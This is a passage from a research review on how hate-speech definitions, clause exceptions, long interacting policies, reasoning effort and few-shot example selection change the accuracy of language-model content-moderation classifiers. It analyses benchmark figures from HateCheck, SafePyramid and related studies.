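Melis and colleagues grouped HateCheck's abilities into classes to see where the scores came from. Three of the classes are difficult: harmless posts that look hateful, such as counter-speech, reclaimed slurs and insults to individuals; hate with altered spelling, such as "h4te"; and hate phrased indirectly, such as advice never to trust a word a woman says. The table gives the percentage of each class that the models got wrong. All the definitions in it include the base and the list of attributes.

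| Model | Type of text | No definition | With implicit-hate clause | With exception | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Harmless look-alikes | 47.59 | 67.18 | 53.92 | 60.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | Misspelled hate | 5.07 | 2.78 | 5.81 | 3.66 |
| Llama-3-8B | Indirect hate | 1.73 | 0.36 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Mistral-7B | Harmless look-alikes | 34.81 | 28.36 | 23.26 | 26.04 |
| Mistral-7B | Misspelled hate | 20.81 | 19.76 | 29.23 | 24.24 |
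| Mistral-7B | Indirect hate | 18.75 | 15.71 | 27.14 | 21.84 |
| Flan-T5-XL | Harmless look-alikes | 58.24 | 49.36 | 47.03 | 48.46 |
| Flan-T5-XL | Misspelled hate | 19.51 | 22.14 | 22.12 | 21.55 |
| Flan-T5-XL | Indirect hate | 14.11 | 12.98 | 14.64 | 13.51 |

(For Mistral's errors on indirect hate, the paper's main text has 29.23% with the exception and 24.24% with both clauses. Those figures repeat the row for misspelled hate, so the table uses the appendix's.)

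Mistral showed the most striking change. Its error rate on harmless look-alikes fell from 34.81% with no definition to 23.26% with the exception, while its error rate on indirect hate rose from 18.75% to 27.14%. But the prompt with the exception also added the base definition and the list of attributes. When the implicit-hate clause replaced the exception, the error rate on look-alikes still fell to 28.36%, so more than half of the improvement didn't require the exception.

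Comparing definitions that differ by one clause gives a fairer estimate. Adding the exception to a definition that already had the implicit-hate clause cut Mistral's errors on harmless look-alikes by 2.3 points and raised its errors on indirect hate by 6.1. It cut Llama-3's errors on look-alikes by 6.9 points and raised those on indirect hate by 1.3. Flan-T5's error rates moved in the same directions by less than a point. Adding the implicit-hate clause to a definition that already had the exception increased errors on look-alikes for all three models.

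These directions match the logical formula, but the clauses also affected posts they don't describe. Neither clause mentions spelling, yet adding the exception raised Mistral's errors on misspelled hate from 19.76% to 24.24%, and adding the implicit-hate clause lowered them from 29.23% to 24.24%. The clauses seem to have changed how likely Mistral was to flag posts in general, as well as how it handled the cases they name.

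The results for the clause about consequences support the same conclusion. The clause is a warning that hate speech can divide communities and incite violence, and it doesn't change which posts qualify. But adding it to the base and attribute list raised Mistral's macro-F1 on HateCheck from 76.87 to 78.44 and lowered Llama-3's from 79.70 to 77.39. This would happen if the clause made both models flag more posts, because Mistral tends to miss hate and Llama-3 tends to flag harmless posts.

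Whether a clause is worth adding therefore depends on the posts as well as the model. On Mistral's figures, the exception reduces total errors only if harmless look-alikes outnumber indirectly hateful posts by more than 2.6 to one, even before counting misspelled hate. Clauses that catch more hate do better on HateCheck because 68% of its items are hateful. On a forum where nearly all posts are harmless, the exception could easily reduce total errors.

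In *What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?*, Dragomir (2026) tested Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with seven whole definitions on 3,728 HateCheck items and found a similar trade-off between false positives and misses. Llama-3's accuracy stayed between 84% and 86%, while its false positive rate ranged from 32% to 47% and the share of hateful posts it missed ranged from 2% to 7%. Under a definition inspired by Croatian criminal law, Llama-3 produced its most false positives (544) and fewest misses (53), whereas Qwen produced its fewest false positives (249) and most misses (469). An operator therefore can't tell from a definition's text alone whether it will make a given model flag more posts or fewer.

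### Quoting hate in order to condemn it

All three models that Melis and colleagues tested did worst on counter-speech that quotes a hateful sentence. A typical example repeats "I hate gay people" and calls anyone who says it a bigot. Averaged over all the definitions, Llama-3 wrongly flagged 93.75% of these posts, Flan-T5 84.81% and Mistral 76.63%.

Philosophers and linguists distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. Someone who quotes a slur to criticise it mentions the slur without using it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) applies this distinction to moderation and considers two kinds of mention, quotations attributed to someone else and discussions of a word as a word. A model that relies mainly on hateful words to classify posts will flag people who quote those words to object to them.

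None of the definitions that Melis and colleagues built mentions quotation or counter-speech. Their exception covers attacks on personality, ideas and opinions, so the failure doesn't show that a clause on quotation or counter-speech would be useless. Dragomir's experiment comes closer to testing such a clause. Under her basic definition, which has no such exclusion, Llama-3 correctly classified 3% of counter-speech that quotes hate speech. The figure rose to 22% under her restrictive definition, which excludes references to hate speech and statements that criticise it, and to 34% under a context-focused definition inspired by Reddit's policy. Llama-3 still flagged about two thirds of these posts under the best definition.

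Compared with the basic definition, the restrictive wording cut Llama-3's false positives from 501 to 424 but raised the number of hateful items the model missed from 84 to 179.

### Why adding a definition can lower the score

A model may already have a workable concept of hate speech, which the definition then interferes with. *Which definition of hate speech*, a thesis on the default behaviour of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, found that both models classify hateful content accurately without guidance and identify the target group well. For such a model, the attributes clause may add little.

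In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) tested nine models on six toxicity datasets. They asked each model to explain the concept in its own words and measured how close the explanation was in meaning to the dataset's definition. Within a dataset, models with closer explanations tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.41 over 54 pairs of model and dataset). The correlation controls for differences between datasets but not between models, so stronger models might be better at both explaining and classifying. Supplying the correct definition raised average accuracy on the five main datasets only from 80.3% to 82.0%, and Qwen-2.5-72B did slightly worse with it. When definitions conflicted with a model's own concept, narrow ones made models flag less and broad ones made them flag more.

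In the first round, Mistral did best with the offensive-language definition or with none. Melis and colleagues suggest that this is because its concept of hate speech resembles offensive language, but its errors fit that explanation poorly. A model that equated hate with offence should flag most insults aimed at individuals, but Mistral wrongly flagged 34% of them, compared with 62% for Llama-3. It also wrongly flagged only 5% of reclaimed slurs and missed 39% of hateful slurs. Mistral seems to flag sparingly, so a broad definition may have helped simply by making it flag more.

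Data leakage is another possible reason. If HateCheck was in Llama-3's training data, the model might recognise the items and do best when the prompt contains nothing else. Melis and colleagues raise this possibility, and note that Flan-T5 is the only model they tested that they know was not trained on the datasets. Flan-T5 is also the model that always gained from definitions, which is consistent with leakage. But a model that had memorised HateCheck's answers would be unlikely to get 47.59% of the harmless look-alikes wrong. Casanova and colleagues, who did not use HateCheck, measured how well models could reproduce the texts in their datasets. This ability did not predict higher accuracy after they accounted for differences between the datasets.

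The wording of a definition can change a model's score even when its content stays the same. According to Melis and colleagues, the definition that comes with Measuring Hate Speech contains exactly the same elements as their own base definition. Llama-3 scored 74.17 with the dataset's wording and 70.72 with theirs. Their appendix lists one more element in the dataset's definition, the extended target, but a gap of 2.1 points remains when their version includes that too. Many of the effects they attribute to adding an element are no larger than this gap.

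The task format can also change labels when the definition stays the same. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, gave seven models, including GPT-5.4, the same definitions and 3,000 tweets in 12 formats. They varied whether the models judged hate and offensive language together or separately, saw one tweet or six at a time, and had to state their confidence. Labels agreed closely across repeated runs in the same format (median kappa 0.91) but less across different formats (0.76). Showing six tweets at a time instead of one lowered the share labelled offensive by 5.9 percentage points on average. If a clause in a definition changes results by two or three points in one format, the effect may not hold in another.

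A model that follows a definition correctly can also be marked wrong because the reference labels come from a different definition. For example, HateCheck labels attacks on gay people as hateful, but Bulgaria's hate speech law does not cover them because it does not list sexual orientation. Bunovska (2026), in *The Alignment of Large Language Models' Responses to Subjective Variations*, therefore relabelled HateCheck separately for each of six definitions. With the new labels, definitions from laws and platform policies generally guided Flan-T5-XL and Qwen2.5-3B better than definitions built from a list of components. A definition's breadth made little difference. Mismatched labels are a smaller problem for Melis and colleagues, who chose datasets whose definitions share the foundational elements.

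### Results from newer models

The clause-by-clause experiment, published in 2025, used models that were small at the time and are now several generations old. Results were also mixed in 2023, when Roy, Harshavardhan and colleagues found in *Probing LLMs for hate speech detection* that adding a definition helped on some datasets and hurt on others.

The pattern has persisted in recent small models. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) compared prompts with and without a definition for seven systems on four hate speech datasets. Six were structured decision models, which choose from a fixed set of answers and give each a score, and the seventh was CoPE, a policy-adaptive guard model. Of the 28 comparisons, eight showed a significant gain, eight a significant loss and 12 no clear difference. The definitions came with descriptions of the labels, so the test measures their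 combined effect. CoPE lost accuracy on three of the four datasets, even though its developers trained it to apply supplied policies.

Adding a definition often changed many individual answers even when the average score changed little. Across the six decision models, it changed between 2.8% and 28% of the answers. For one system based on the 2B version of Qwen3.5, nearly one answer in five changed on Learning from the Worst, while macro-F1 moved by less than a point. With the 4B version, the definition changed 21% of the answers on the same dataset, 7% from wrong to right and 14% from right to wrong.

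Paschalides and colleagues tested two large commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol, only with definitions. On HateCheck, their macro-F1 scores were 0.974 and 0.976. Sol's score means it made fewer than 80 errors on 3,728 items, while Llama-3 made 585 under Dragomir's basic definition, so Sol is unlikely to have failed on counter-speech on the scale that Llama-3 did. But HateCheck has been public since 2021, and the newer models may have seen it in training. On the real comments in Measuring Hate Speech, the same two models scored only 0.691 and 0.682. On HateXplain, a set of posts from Twitter and Gab, Luna caught 94% of the hateful posts, but only 49% of the posts it flagged were hateful.

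In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) gave large models, including GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, definitions that ranged from short ones to documents of up to several hundred lines. The choice of definition mattered least for hate speech. When GPT-5.4 labelled 392 conversations under six definitions, any two sets of labels, including those from human annotators, differed on 3 to 20 conversations per 1,000 for hate speech and 209 to 587 for non-violent crime. Berlin and Swanda attribute the agreement on hate speech to its tight boundaries, which most definitions capture in a sentence. However, the conversations came from HarmBench, a safety benchmark with no hate speech category, and definitions will rarely conflict over hate speech in material that contains little of it. The experiment also measured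 agreement between labels, which can be high even when the labels are wrong.

No published study appears to have tested the largest current models by adding and removing single clauses of a definition. It is therefore unknown whether an exception causes as many missed posts with these models as it did with Mistral.

### Asking about each condition separately

An operator can turn each condition in a definition into a question for the model and combine the answers with a fixed rule, instead of giving the model the whole definition and asking for a verdict. *xList-Hate* (2026) takes this approach to hate speech, using yes-or-no questions. Two of the questions cover necessary conditions, namely that the text targets someone for a protected characteristic and that it is hostile or derogatory.

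Paschalides and colleagues tested the method on four datasets. The questions covered targeting and abuse for three of them, and scope, intent and type of conduct for the fourth, Learning from the Worst. Outside HateCheck, the method improved macro-F1 in six of 30 comparisons and lowered it in 11. On HateCheck it produced no significant improvement.

Five of the six improvements came mainly from fewer false positives. The 2B Qwen3.5 system had labelled almost every comment in Measuring Hate Speech as hate. Asking about each condition separately corrected 1,255 of its false positives, and in 96% of those cases the model classified the comment as abusive but not aimed at anyone's identity. It applied the attributes condition correctly when asked about it alone, but not within the full definition.

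The losses show that one strict condition can block correct verdicts. On Learning from the Worst, the share of hateful posts caught by a small model called Laya fell from 55% to 28%, most often because it answered "no" to the question about intent. Another model, Decider, fell from 76% to 17% on HateCheck. The method records each answer, so an operator can see which condition blocked a flag, but a person has to label the conditions separately to establish whether the answer was wrong.

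## Policy length, exceptions and rules that interact

A full policy contains many rules, and some of them change how others apply. A forum might ban posting home addresses, allow it when the address is also a business, and ban it again when the post urges people to go there. A model applying this policy has to find the relevant rules among many and work out how they combine.

### Advice on writing policies

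OpenAI wrote its guide to gpt-oss-safeguard (October 2025) with ROOST, which makes open-source tools for online safety. OpenAI and ROOST recommend dividing a policy into four parts:

1. The instruction tells the model what to do and how to answer.
2. The definitions briefly explain key terms.
3. The criteria describe content that violates the policy and content that doesn't.
4. The examples are four to six short labelled items near the boundary, some on each side of it.

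The guide warns against words like "generally" and "usually", which can cause confusion and false positives. If some cases really are ambiguous, the policy should specify that they go to a human reviewer. It should also state which rule applies when two conflict, and which violation takes priority when a post contains several.

OpenAI and ROOST say that gpt-oss-safeguard can handle policies of about 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but that those of 400 to 600 tokens worked best in early testing. They suggest compressing each policy in a longer set to 300 to 600 tokens. A prompt can include several policies, but each added policy brings "small but meaningful degradations in accuracy".

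The guide offers practitioner advice and includes no ablations (experiments that remove or change one feature at a time), so readers can't tell how large these effects are or whether they apply to other models. Detail can also justify a longer policy, as it did for Bluesky.

Even the guide's sample spam policy has rules that can conflict. One lowers the severity by one level if a case is unclear, and another assigns the top level, SP4, to anything involving fraud. Both could apply to a message that might be phishing, and the policy doesn't specify which takes precedence. The codes also skip from SP0 to SP2, so lowering an SP2 post by one level would give SP1, which doesn't exist.

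### Rules that change other rules

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, June 2026) tests how well models apply policies with many rules. The benchmark has 1,000 invented conversations between users and chatbots, each paired with three policies of increasing difficulty. The 3,000 policies contain 61,699 distinct rules. For each policy, a model has to list every rule the chatbot broke.

First-level policies have about 16 independent rules. Roughly half are distractors, which are rules on the same subject that the chatbot didn't break. Second-level policies keep these rules and add about 13 exceptions and conditional rules. An exception cancels another rule in certain circumstances and usually replaces it with a different requirement. A conditional rule makes another rule stricter. Third-level policies have about 33 rules, written in the terms of an invented regulatory framework so that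 a model can't rely on knowledge of real laws.

In one conversation, the founder of a start-up asks how to store voice recordings from people's homes without asking for consent each time. The chatbot gives technical help mixed with advice to see a lawyer. It breaks six of the 17 first-level rules and seven of the 30 second-level rules, but only three rules are on both lists. The table shows the results for four of the first-level rules.

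| First-level rule | Broken at first level? | Added rule | What happened | Second-level answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12: no anonymisation methods as a way around consent | Yes | Exception 19: allowed once someone has named a specific privacy law, if the chatbot adds that anonymisation may not replace consent | The chatbot added this | Neither rule broken |
| 17: no steps for collecting sensitive voice data without prompting users | Yes | Exception 18: allowed if the user mentions children and the chatbot acknowledges the risk, but it must describe a way to verify parental consent | The chatbot described none | Rule 18 broken instead of 17 |
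| 7: no storage code without advice to consult a professional | No | Conditional rule 24: if the user cites tight deadlines, the chatbot must also warn of legal penalties | The chatbot gave no such warning | Rule 7 broken |
| 4: no storage code for a user who is avoiding consent | Yes | Exception 22: allowed if the user cites a senior engineer's order and gives a ticket number | The user cited the engineer but gave no number | Rule 4 still broken |

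The third-level policy for this conversation introduces a status called "Lapsed Standing". A conversation enters this status once the chatbot has given usable technical instructions and the user has said that the business lacks a required registration. The chatbot must then stop giving such instructions. To apply the rule, a model has to learn the term from the policy and track the status across turns.

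### What an exact-match score means

Under exact match, a case counts as correct only if the model lists every broken rule and no others. If a model judges each of *n* rules correctly with probability *a*, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole list right with probability *a*ⁿ. GPT-5.5's first-level score of 54.0% over an average of 16.1 rules therefore implies a per-rule accuracy of 0.54^(1/16.1), or about 96%. Its third-level score of 12.9% over 33 rules implies about 94%.

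The table gives exact-match scores for five of the models, with the implied accuracy per rule in brackets. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1 (96.7) | 30.4 (95.9) | 13.7 (94.2) |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0 (96.2) | 35.3 (96.4) | 12.9 (94.0) |
| Grok 4.3 | 52.7 (96.1) | 19.3 (94.4) | 3.5 (90.3) |
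| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41.0 (94.6) | 30.2 (95.9) | 13.1 (94.0) |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6 (94.3) | 2.0 (87.3) | 0.2 (82.8) |

Zhang and colleagues read the drop from the first level to the second as evidence that exceptions and conditional rules are hard. For GPT-5.5, much of the drop comes from having more rules to judge. At 96.2% accuracy per rule, a model would get all 28.7 rules of an average second-level policy right in 33% of cases, and GPT-5.5 did so in 35.3%. This comparison slightly overstates GPT-5.5's performance, because about seven of the added rules are conditional rules, which never belong in the answer. Without them, GPT-5.5's implied accuracy per rule at the second level is 95.3%, and the longer list explains a little over half of the drop. Interacting rules seem to be a serious problem for Grok 4.3 and gpt-oss-safeguard, whose implied accuracy falls much further.

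GPT-5.5's implied accuracy falls at the third level, but unfamiliar terms may not be the only reason. Third-level policies are also longer, have more conditional rules and come from a different model. GPT-5.4 wrote the first-level policies, Gemini 3.1 Pro the second and Claude Opus 4.6 the third.

Errors are also unlikely to be independent. A model that misunderstands "Lapsed Standing" will probably misjudge every rule that uses the term. Clustering leaves more cases with no errors, so an estimate of per-rule accuracy based on exact match is too high. Zhang and colleagues also compare the model's list of broken rules with the reference list and report the share of all listed rules that appear on only one. For GPT-5.5 at the third level, this share is 30.8%. If misses and false alarms were equally common, the model would have made about 2.5 errors per case, for a per-rule accuracy of 92.5%.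 A model that never listed any rule would score 79%, because the chatbot breaks only 6.8 of the 33 rules on average.

An operator needs an exact list of broken rules if it tells users which rules they broke or sets penalties by rule, but a forum that only hides bad posts can tolerate a wrong rule number. A more lenient score allows one missed rule and one false alarm in a typical case, with five to nine broken rules. By that measure, GPT-5.5 scored 84.8%, 74.6% and 44.5% on the three levels. All these scores exclude cases that a model refused to judge, which were 7.9% of the total for GPT-5.5.

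Later models such as GPT-6 Sol appear to have no published SafePyramid scores, so the results may understate what current models can do.

### How GPT-5.5 misread the rules

Zhang and colleagues examined samples of GPT-5.5's errors alongside the reasoning it wrote before answering, though a model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal what caused its answer. On independent rules, GPT-5.5 often matched words without checking who had said what. For example, one rule forbids the chatbot from suggesting that an AI could qualify as a paper's co-author based on how much text it wrote. GPT-5.5 flagged a violation when the chatbot said that "some might argue" this, then explained that most academic guidelines rule it out. Older models make a similar mistake when they flag people who quote hate speech to condemn it. Matching on surface cues accounted for 54% of the sampled errors on rules that weren't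 distractors.

With distractors, the most common error was overlooking a qualifying word. For example, a rule against giving *exact* deletion deadlines for biometric data doesn't cover advice to delete the data "after the event, perhaps", but GPT-5.5 applied the rule anyway.

Exceptions caused most models' errors at the second level. In 43% of the sampled exception errors, GPT-5.5 applied an exception whose conditions hadn't been met. For example, one exception covers users who ask *exclusively* about the ethics of balancing religious freedom against child welfare. The user asked about that, but in the next turn asked for detailed criteria for identifying abuse. GPT-5.5 applied the exception based on the first question alone. It then reported that the chatbot had broken the exception's replacement requirement, which didn't apply.

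At the third level, GPT-5.5 more often listed conditional rules themselves as broken, instead of the rules they make stricter. These false alarms rose from 2% per case at the second level to 26% at the third. In one conversation, GPT-5.5 correctly handled a conditional rule written in plain language but got the same type of rule wrong when it used the framework's terms.

The policies had already passed a strict drafting check, but better drafting might still prevent some of these errors. At the second level, each exception had to name the rule it overrides, state its trigger and give the replacement requirement, and words like "reasonable" and "excessive" weren't allowed. However, in the voice-recording policy the exceptions come after all the ordinary rules, so a model has to connect rule 4 with an exception that appears 18 places later. Putting each exception directly below its rule would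 be an easy change to test.

### Reference labels set by model vote

Language models also set SafePyramid's reference labels. For each rule, three models that hadn't written the policy voted on whether the chatbot had broken it, and two votes decided the label. Human experts then reviewed a random sample of cases and agreed with the models more than 90% of the time. They removed the cases where they disagreed with the label or found it ambiguous.

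Exact match is very sensitive to labeling errors. If 2% of the labels were wrong and the errors were independent, a perfect model would match the full list in only 72% of first-level cases and 51% of third-level cases.

Some labels are debatable. In the voice-recording conversation, the user says that his boss believes a research exemption applies. Under one exception, the chatbot may supply a database design in this situation if it warns that such claims need independent legal verification. The chatbot replied that "Authority claims like that need verification" and recommended consulting a professional. The reply is a violation according to the reference labels, though a human moderator could easily accept this warning as sufficient.

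GPT-5.4 was one of the three models that voted on the third-level labels, yet it matched the full list in only 15.7% of third-level cases when it had to produce the list itself. Voting may have been easier because the voters judged each rule separately with a checklist and had to cite evidence. GPT-5.4 may also have been outvoted often. Zhang and colleagues didn't test trained human moderators on the same task, so it's unclear what score would count as good.

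### Judging one rule at a time

Zhang and colleagues also asked some models about each rule separately and combined the answers into a list. They compared the two methods using the rule matching rate, which averages exact match with three more lenient versions. In a case with six broken rules, a perfect list gets full credit, a list with at most one missing rule and one extra rule gets half, and anything worse gets none.

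| Model | Method | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented frameworks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Whole policy | 56.8 | 12.1 | 2.1 | 23.6 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | One rule at a time | 65.3 | 64.7 | 27.2 | 52.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | Whole policy | 70.7 | 56.8 | 32.9 | 54.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | One rule at a time | 64.5 | 69.9 | 32.1 | 55.5 |

gpt-oss-safeguard-120b more than doubled its average and came close to GPT-5.5. Much of its trouble with whole policies may therefore come from handling many rules at once. The conversations are the same at every level, so the extra tokens in the longer prompts all belong to the policy. By that reckoning, second-level policies run to at least 1,200 tokens and third-level ones to at least 2,700, far above the 400 to 600 that its developer recommends.

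GPT-5.5's average rose by only 1.3 points, but its score rose by 13 points on exceptions and conditions and fell by six on independent rules. Seeing the whole list may help a model choose between similar rules, which would explain the loss.

Each separate question also came with the relevant parts of the policy already gathered, so some of the gain on interacting rules must come from the models not having to search for exceptions. An operator could gather these parts once, when writing the policy, because each exception names the rule it changes. The main drawback of separate questions is that a policy with 33 rules needs 33 answers for every conversation.

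Some guard models still perform poorly when given one rule at a time. DynaGuard-8B averaged only 6.5% this way. Splitting a single definition into its conditions, as Paschalides and colleagues did for hate speech, is riskier still, and SafePyramid's questions did not split rules in this way.

### More reasoning and more steps

Many models let the operator choose how much they reason before answering. Zhang and colleagues raised GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from low to the highest setting. Its rule matching rate hardly changed on independent rules, but it rose by 5.5 points on exceptions and conditions and by 14.5 points on invented frameworks.

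Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, found a similar pattern in smaller models. They rated each pairing of an input and a policy as easy or hard by how often three other models agreed on it. Reasoning raised the F1 of a small Gemma model by seven to nine points on hard pairings and made little difference on easy ones. They also trained the Gemma model to decide when to reason, and compared its verdicts with those it gave without reasoning. By the end of training, reasoning corrected a wrong verdict in about 23% of the cases where the model used it, but made a right verdict wrong in about 17%.

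More reasoning can also lower accuracy overall. On the same paper's test of unfamiliar policies, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b had an F1 of 86.7% at low reasoning effort, 86.6% at medium and 77.7% at high. Across all the paper's tests, the average time per answer rose from 8 seconds at low effort to 63 at high. Kazemi Rad and colleagues don't explain the drop in F1. Some of the longest answers may have been cut off by a limit on output length, which OpenAI and ROOST advise against setting for this model.

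An agent harness is software that lets a model work through a task in several steps, use tools and check its own results. Zhang and colleagues tried two programming harnesses, Codex and Claude Code, on 900 of their cases. Claude Code raised Claude Opus 4.7's average rule matching rate from 55.2% to 60.4%, with the largest gain on exceptions and conditions (52.6% to 62.0%). GPT-5.4 gained about two points with either harness. Neither model improved much on independent rules. Working in several steps makes more sense for appeals and difficult cases than for every post on a busy platform.

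### Long policies and finding the relevant rules

A long policy isn't always harder to apply than a short one. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026), which shares its name with a different guard model, used policies of 1 to 100 rules to judge the actions of AI agents. Its 8B model listed exactly the right rules in 77.1% of cases, compared with 52.7% for GPT-5.2. The 8B model scored 77.2% on policies of 51 to 100 rules, and its scores didn't fall steadily as policies got longer.

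These scores are not comparable with SafePyramid's. In half of the examples the agent broke no rule, so a model that always answered "none" would score 50%. The long and short policies also came with different examples, and the guard model was trained on data from the same source. On DynaBench, a separate test whose rules include simple instructions such as never using emojis, GPT-5.2 scored 82.9% and the guard model 70.7%. Measuring the effect of length alone would require adding irrelevant rules to a policy and keeping everything else the same, and neither benchmark reports such a comparison.

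Another approach is to have the model select the relevant rules first. Li and colleagues designed their guard model, LPG, to identify the user's intent, select the rules that might apply and apply only those. They argue that a model left to reason freely tends to skim the policy and rely on its earlier safety training instead.

Giving a classifier too few policies can also cause errors. In *Jev-Guard*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) gave a small classifier either one policy that it had selected from a set of 73, or all 73 in one prompt. On 86 cases with safety labels, it was right 66% of the time with the selected policy and 79% with the full set. Accuracy was still only 67% when the researchers supplied the correct policy, so choosing the wrong one wasn't the main problem.

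The classifier flagged far more content with the full set. It missed 11 of 50 unsafe cases, down from 28, but wrongly flagged seven of 36 safe cases, up from one. Accuracy may therefore have risen because the classifier flagged more readily, which helps when most test cases are unsafe. The full set also made its category labels much less usable. In 115 of 128 cases, it gave at least one label from outside the relevant policy, compared with 12 when it used the policy it had selected.

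## How few-shot examples shift a model's judgements

Even a policy with clear rules and exceptions leaves some posts borderline. An operator can add few-shot examples to the prompt to show the model where the boundary is. The examples also convey information the operator may not have intended, such as how often people seem to break the rules.

### What an example can convey

Labelled posts can show a model how to format its answer, which labels exist, how common violations seem to be, and where a label's boundary lies. Few-shot calibration concerns the boundary, but any of the four can raise accuracy.

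In *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, Ovcharov (2026) asked open-weight models to sort Ukrainian news into seven topics. Without examples, Mistral 7B got 6.9% right, which is worse than guessing, probably because it failed to answer in a usable form. With examples, it got 54.4% right. Across ten models, examples added an average of 24 points on the news task but only 3.4 on predicting the outcomes of court cases. The legal examples may have helped less because Ovcharov cut each one to 300 characters.

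Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model, did slightly worse with examples on both tasks. When Ovcharov left the examples in the prompt but blocked the model's attention to them, its news accuracy rose from 55.9% to 59.3%, a gain of seven items out of 204. Without any examples in the prompt, it scored 58.3%.

Examples can also teach a model the label names. *You Only Edit Once* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on Banking77, a set of bank customers' questions with 77 possible labels. The models averaged 4% accuracy with one random example in the prompt and 90% with the most similar example. The 4% score suggests that the models had to learn the label names from the examples, since one example reveals only one of the 77 names. A moderation policy normally lists its labels, so a badly chosen example should reduce accuracy much less in moderation.

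*Beyond the Flag* (2026) tested how examples affect where a model draws the boundaries between labels in a task close to moderation, grading Reddit posts by severity of suicide risk. Adding 32 examples barely changed macro-F1, which weights all classes equally (0.555 to 0.567). Quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises distant misses more than near ones, rose from 0.698 to 0.769. So by macro-F1 the model was barely better at naming the exact level, but its misses landed closer to the correct one. That would help a team that reviews the most urgent posts first.

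### Order, balance and random labels

Early studies of few-shot prompting found it unstable. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) gave a small version of GPT-3 four labelled film reviews and asked it to classify others as positive or negative. Reordering the four examples could move accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%.

They traced much of this to two biases. Majority label bias is a tendency to repeat the most common label in the examples, and recency bias is a tendency to repeat the labels nearest the end. Recency bias could outweigh majority label bias. After three positive reviews and one negative one, the model called nearly 90% of new reviews negative. On a 14-topic task, adding a single example lowered average accuracy from 36.0% to 25.9%, because the model kept repeating that example's label.

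Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tried all 24 orders of four examples on several versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3. The best orders exceeded 85% accuracy. The worst were close to 50%, mostly because the model gave nearly every text the same label. Good orders didn't transfer between models. One order scored 88.7% with the largest GPT-2 but 51.6% with the next largest.

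Min, Lyu and colleagues reported in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) that giving the examples random labels barely lowered accuracy on many classification tasks. They concluded that examples work largely by showing the format, the label set and the kind of text to expect. This is plausible when the model already knows the task, as it does with film reviews. A model can't know in advance what a particular forum counts as harassment, so wrong labels should lower accuracy more there.

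Later work found that order still matters, but much less. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models, including GPT-5-nano, on topic sorting, general knowledge and mathematics. They put each of ten sets of examples into ten different orders. The standard deviation of accuracy was 1.97 points when only the order changed and 2.25 points when only the examples changed. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, the best of ten orders would beat the worst by about six points, compared with 39 in the 2021 experiment. GPT-5-nano's accuracy was no steadier than the average model's.

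An operator can search for a good example order. On the classification tasks, trying 16 to 32 orders on labelled development data reached 98% of the best order's accuracy, and about 250 labelled items were enough. But the best order for one mathematics dataset gave no advantage on another, so the search has to be repeated for each new task. An operator can also correct the model's scores arithmetically, although *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (Gundem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that many such corrections only move the decision threshold.

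### Choosing examples from past decisions

Suppose a forum has 10,000 past decisions and room for six of them in its prompt. The simplest method is to draw six at random. If 2.7% of posts break the rules, there is an 85% chance that all six will be harmless (0.973⁶). Drawing three harmless posts and three violations fixes this, but makes violations look far more common than they are.

Retrieval picks new examples for each post, while the other two methods can use one fixed set for every post. The software turns each past post into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It does the same for the new post, compares it with the past ones, and puts the six most similar into the prompt with their labels.

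The nearest posts may all resemble the new one in the same way. Take a post that reads "Free spins with my code, and my cousin cleared his debts in a week." The six nearest posts might all be about free spins, leaving the claim about debt without a precedent. Coverage-based selection chooses the examples as a group to avoid this. One way to score a group *E* is

coverage(*E*) = Σ_w max_{e ∈ E} sim(*w*, *e*)

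where *w* runs over the words of the new post and sim(*w*, *e*) measures how well the best match in example *e* fits that word. The software starts with an empty group and keeps adding the example that raises the total most. A second post about free spins adds little, because the first has already matched those words, so a post about debt gets the next place.

*Towards Safer Social Media Platforms* (Bonagiri, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested coverage-based selection of few-shot examples on 3,000 YouTube videos, half of them harmful. Four models classified each video as harmful or harmless from its title alone. Without examples, accuracy ranged from 65% for Mistral-7B to 70% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. With 8 to 14 examples, accuracy rose by five to ten percentage points. GPT-4o-mini reached 78.6% with 12 examples, while Prototypical Networks, an older few-shot learning method, reached 67.6% with the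 same number.

The examples in this experiment could add a lot to the basic prompt, which didn't define harm. The dataset counts clickbait and addictive content as harmful, but a model might reasonably call them harmless. Adding definitions of the harm categories raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by at most 0.37 points, perhaps because the examples had already provided much of the same information. The main comparison is between no examples and retrieved ones, so it doesn't separate the benefit of having examples from the benefit of choosing them well.

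Domain experts matched the reference labels about 91% of the time. Three votes set each reference label, one from an expert and the other two from crowdworkers and a GPT model, so the 91% isn't an independent ceiling.

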